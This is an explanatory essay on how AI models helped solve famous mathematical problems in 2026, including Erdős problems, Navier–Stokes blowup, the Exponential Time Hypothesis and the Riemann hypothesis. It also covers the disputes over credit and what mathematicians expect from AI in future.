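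Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, from August 2026, gives several reasons why the problems suited AI. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other fields. They range from minor puzzles to deep questions, so AI could solve at least some of them despite its very uneven abilities. Bloom had also worked out what Erdős meant where the wording was vague, and companies realised that the list could serve as a benchmark.

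Some of the problems were open only because nobody had looked hard enough. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price, a fellow AI enthusiast, had solved Problem 333 with a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. The pair succeeded with Problem 728 in early January. They had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier.

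In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. This success rate of about 2.5% fits Tao's description of models that search long lists of problems for the easy ones.

### The unit distance conjecture

The 1946 problem was much harder. If you place n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With four points, the corners of a square give 4 pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give 5.

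For large n, a square grid with neighbours one unit apart gives almost 2n pairs, because each interior point has four partners and each pair has two points. Shrinking the grid so that points 5 spacings apart are one unit apart gives more pairs. Since 3² + 4² = 5², an interior point now has 12 partners, four along the grid lines and eight at an angle, and a large grid gives almost 6n pairs. Other distances give even more. But the number of partners in such grids grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

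On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. For infinitely many values of n, its arrangements have at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Even if δ is tiny, this eventually overtakes every grid of the older kind. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. It doesn't settle how fast the number of pairs can grow, since the upper limit that mathematicians had proved was a multiple of n^(4/3).

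OpenAI said the model found the solution autonomously. The model did so during a routine evaluation, according to the blogger Alberto on The Algorithmic Bridge. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that."

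OpenAI released the companion paper with the result, so it was not an independent review. But mathematicians quickly built on the proof, which they rarely do when a proof is wrong or trivial. Within weeks they had substantially improved on the construction. Bloom and three others also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

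More results followed in July. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour. The conjecture is that, in any network you can't cut in two by removing a single line, you can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomials can undo other polynomials. Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the counterexample by brute force.

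On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results and said that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at its public prices. OpenAI's Noam Brown cautioned that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

### Navier–Stokes blowup

Five weeks later OpenAI solved one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water. The main equation is

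∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is an outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The term with ν represents viscosity, or friction within the fluid, which tends to smooth out the motion. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

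As a toy example of how that could happen, suppose the speed in a small region doubles in one second, doubles again in the next half second, then again in the next quarter second, and so on. The speed doubles infinitely many times within two seconds. The energy in the region is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed, so it doesn't grow if the volume shrinks to a quarter or less each time the speed doubles.

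The prize problem requires the outside force f to stay smooth. If you choose a motion that blows up and let f be whatever makes the equation balance, f will usually become infinite too.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way around this by combining infinitely many layers of flow. Tao (2026) explained in a Mastodon post that the larger, slower patterns amplify the finer ones until those take over, and then the process repeats. By 2023 the pair had produced blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but the force they used was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the AI-assisted work that followed relied heavily on theirs.

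OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti". The large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth while the speed becomes infinite. The official problem statement allows a counterexample of this kind.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, but people at OpenAI did a good deal of steering:

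- They chose the problem and gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to find a blowup.
- After about 100 agents had found a blowup in the Euler equations without any outside force, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They switched to a better version of the model when it became available.
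- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a formal proof in Lean. However, a paper that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but may not cover each step of the written argument.

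On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the proof followed one of the expected routes, in which a computer builds an approximate solution that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument turns this into an exact one. The proof relied heavily on AI and has a Lean version.

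### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's result in September. They had been working on related problems for most of a year, using several companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They planned to write it up properly, but after word of their progress reached OpenAI, they released their work just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next morning.

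Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used the company's model to finish the work with a single prompt, Scientific American reported. OpenAI says that it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later traced one of these rumours to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, but acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

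Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in his research. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said the prompts Buckmaster had sent to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Outsiders can't check this without access to the company's records.

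Even if OpenAI is right about the data, the rumour helped it by prompting it to start. The rumour was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Millennium problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) pointed out that other researchers face the question of whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

The mathematicians agreed more readily about the earlier work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves."

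### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October AI overturned a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. The assumption concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which starts with n quantities, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The goal is to determine whether you can choose values that satisfy every condition.

You could try all 2ⁿ combinations, but 30 quantities already give more than a billion. Better algorithms had reduced the number of steps to roughly 1.3ⁿ. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, and every algorithm needs at least cⁿ steps for some fixed number c greater than 1, perhaps 1.01. Researchers had used this hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems are hard.

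On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Once n is large enough, the algorithm takes fewer steps than 1.3ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ or the nth power of any other fixed number above 1. This doesn't necessarily make it useful for puzzles of practical size. It also leaves open the P versus NP problem, which asks in effect whether a much faster kind of algorithm exists.

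Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They must therefore have understood the idea quickly, and their proofs provide a check that does not depend on either company.

### Riemann and Poincaré

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is a claim about where a function connected with the prime numbers can equal zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false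 one.

GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof. Grigori Perelman's 2002–2003 proof settled a different conjecture of Poincaré's.

### Did the robots reach the summit?

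In April Tao compared AI to jumping robots that were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". By November AI had helped to solve two Millennium problems, which are Everests by almost any standard. Tao had allowed for AI to improve, and his description may well have been fair in April, but it was out of date by November.

The limit on proof length disappeared just as fast. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that a hundred pages was still out of reach. Six months later, according to Torres, written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code.

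Whether AI can now plan its own approach to a problem is harder to judge. On Navier–Stokes, people had already developed the approach, and they coordinated the agents. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work on the Riemann hypothesis, so neither case shows that AI can do without human strategy. By the companies' accounts, the unit distance construction and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm needed far less help, but nobody outside the companies saw how the models found them.

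Many of the famous results settle a question by providing an example. These include the unit distance arrangements, the Jacobian counterexample, the fluid that blows up and the exotic spheres. Problems of this kind suited AI from the start, though the examples are now much harder to find and check. The Riemann hypothesis and the cycle double cover conjecture are exceptions, because their proofs have to cover infinitely many cases.

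Kevin Buzzard's 2022 promise to eat his hat applied only to a computer working alone, so Alpöge's guidance probably also means he doesn't have to do it over the Riemann hypothesis. But the promise covered other open problems, and the unit distance conjecture probably qualifies.

### Is π + e a fraction?

The Everest that Pak chose, whether π + e can be written as a fraction of whole numbers, seems to be still unsolved, since no proof either way appears to have been published by early December 2026. Mathematicians know that neither π nor e can be written as such a fraction, but their sum still could be, just as √2 and 2 − √2 add up to 2.

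They can prove a little more. The numbers π and e are the two solutions of

x² − (π + e)x + πe = 0.

If both π + e and π × e were fractions, π would solve a polynomial equation with fractions as coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it doesn't, so at least one of the two numbers is not a fraction. Nobody knew how to show which. Calculating more digits of π + e doesn't help, because however many are calculated, some fraction's decimal expansion starts with the same digits.

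Pak's forecast has therefore held for eight months, but it covers centuries. There is now less reason to believe it, because other problems that had resisted mathematicians for over a century have been solved. On the other hand, an AI system has much less theory to draw on for π + e than for the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the proof of that hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

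### Litt's twenty years

Litt's forecast runs until 2046, and so far it looks too cautious. His views had already been changing. In January 2026 he said that AI was at "about the level of a contest problem". In his February essay, he wrote that he expected to lose a bet he made in March 2025. He had bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a similar cost to human experts, papers as good as the best few of 2025.

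Castelvecchi's article appeared in the 21 May issue of Nature, which came out the day after the unit distance announcement. In the article, Litt said he was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved so far but thought the sceptics were wrong about its future. He was puzzled that the models were not yet making big discoveries, since they could draw on far more mathematics than any person and could work without rest.

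His forecast has already come true if the "measurable ways" are famous problems solved in 2026, since AI systems have solved more of them than any single mathematician, though often with expert help. But they have not outdone individual mathematicians at producing ideas that other people can readily learn from and use.

### Helper or replacement?

Eight months of evidence cannot settle a forecast as broad as the one that AI would not replace mathematicians, but people have already left some kinds of problem to AI. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Tao has also stepped back from the community around Bloom's website, to focus on getting work done.

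Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, reacted differently. He says that AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is, but he enjoys simplifying and generalising its ideas, and people now contact him to work together. He compares doing mathematics to playing the piano, which people do even if a machine could play better.

Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is similarly on the verge of being "solved". The analogy is imperfect because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas mathematicians also decide which questions to ask. Writing in October in *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) still found mathematicians' online responses generally positive in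 tone, although they all recognised that their daily work would change.

In his August essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research tasks, and considers what mathematicians should then value. He doesn't defend the limits he described in April. He expects a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs pile up faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. As a rule of thumb, he says authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he wrote, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when Alpöge released it.

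### What AI still does badly

Of the limits the mathematicians named, AI's difficulty in explaining mathematics is the best supported. In September the software developer Ioannis Tsiokos used GPT-6 Astra to find a single shape that fills three-dimensional space, but only in patterns that never repeat. He said he understood the geometric idea but not the mathematics of the proof. The AI-written paper was 61 pages long. Kakaes reported that Chaim Goodman-Strauss, who had helped to prove a similar result in two dimensions, expressed the core of the argument in eight pages.

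Other cases support this. Alpöge's paper on the six-dimensional sphere was hard even for experts to follow, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers he had rushed out in September, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticised OpenAI's large October release for failing to credit ideas properly and for splitting 372 results across 719 files. Some of these faults reflect haste or company policy rather than what the models can do. But Tsiokos and the companies used some of the strongest models available, and people still had to rewrite the results.

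Better prose might not be enough. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished, because the awkward passages in a person's writing often show readers which parts are difficult. He learned a lot by struggling through the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain.

There is less evidence on whether AI can ask good questions or build theories. Noam Brown of OpenAI, which made Astra, said in August that the model was not "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics. He had little reason to play down its abilities, but this was an informal remark about one model, and OpenAI's next model was much stronger. Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, said in May that choosing problems was a judgement call that people would keep making "for a while". Nobody seems to have tested this ability the way First Proof tests proofs, and such a test would be hard to run because mathematicians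 may need years to see which questions were worth asking.

A result takes even longer to become part of the standard theory of a field. Tao considers this the most valuable stage of research and the one AI can speed up least, because mathematicians first have to agree on the best way to state and prove the result.

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer would hardly affect weather forecasting, and much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while trying to solve it. Goodman-Strauss's colleague Craig Kaplan made a similar point about tilings, writing that the path people took "was often more important than the final answer".
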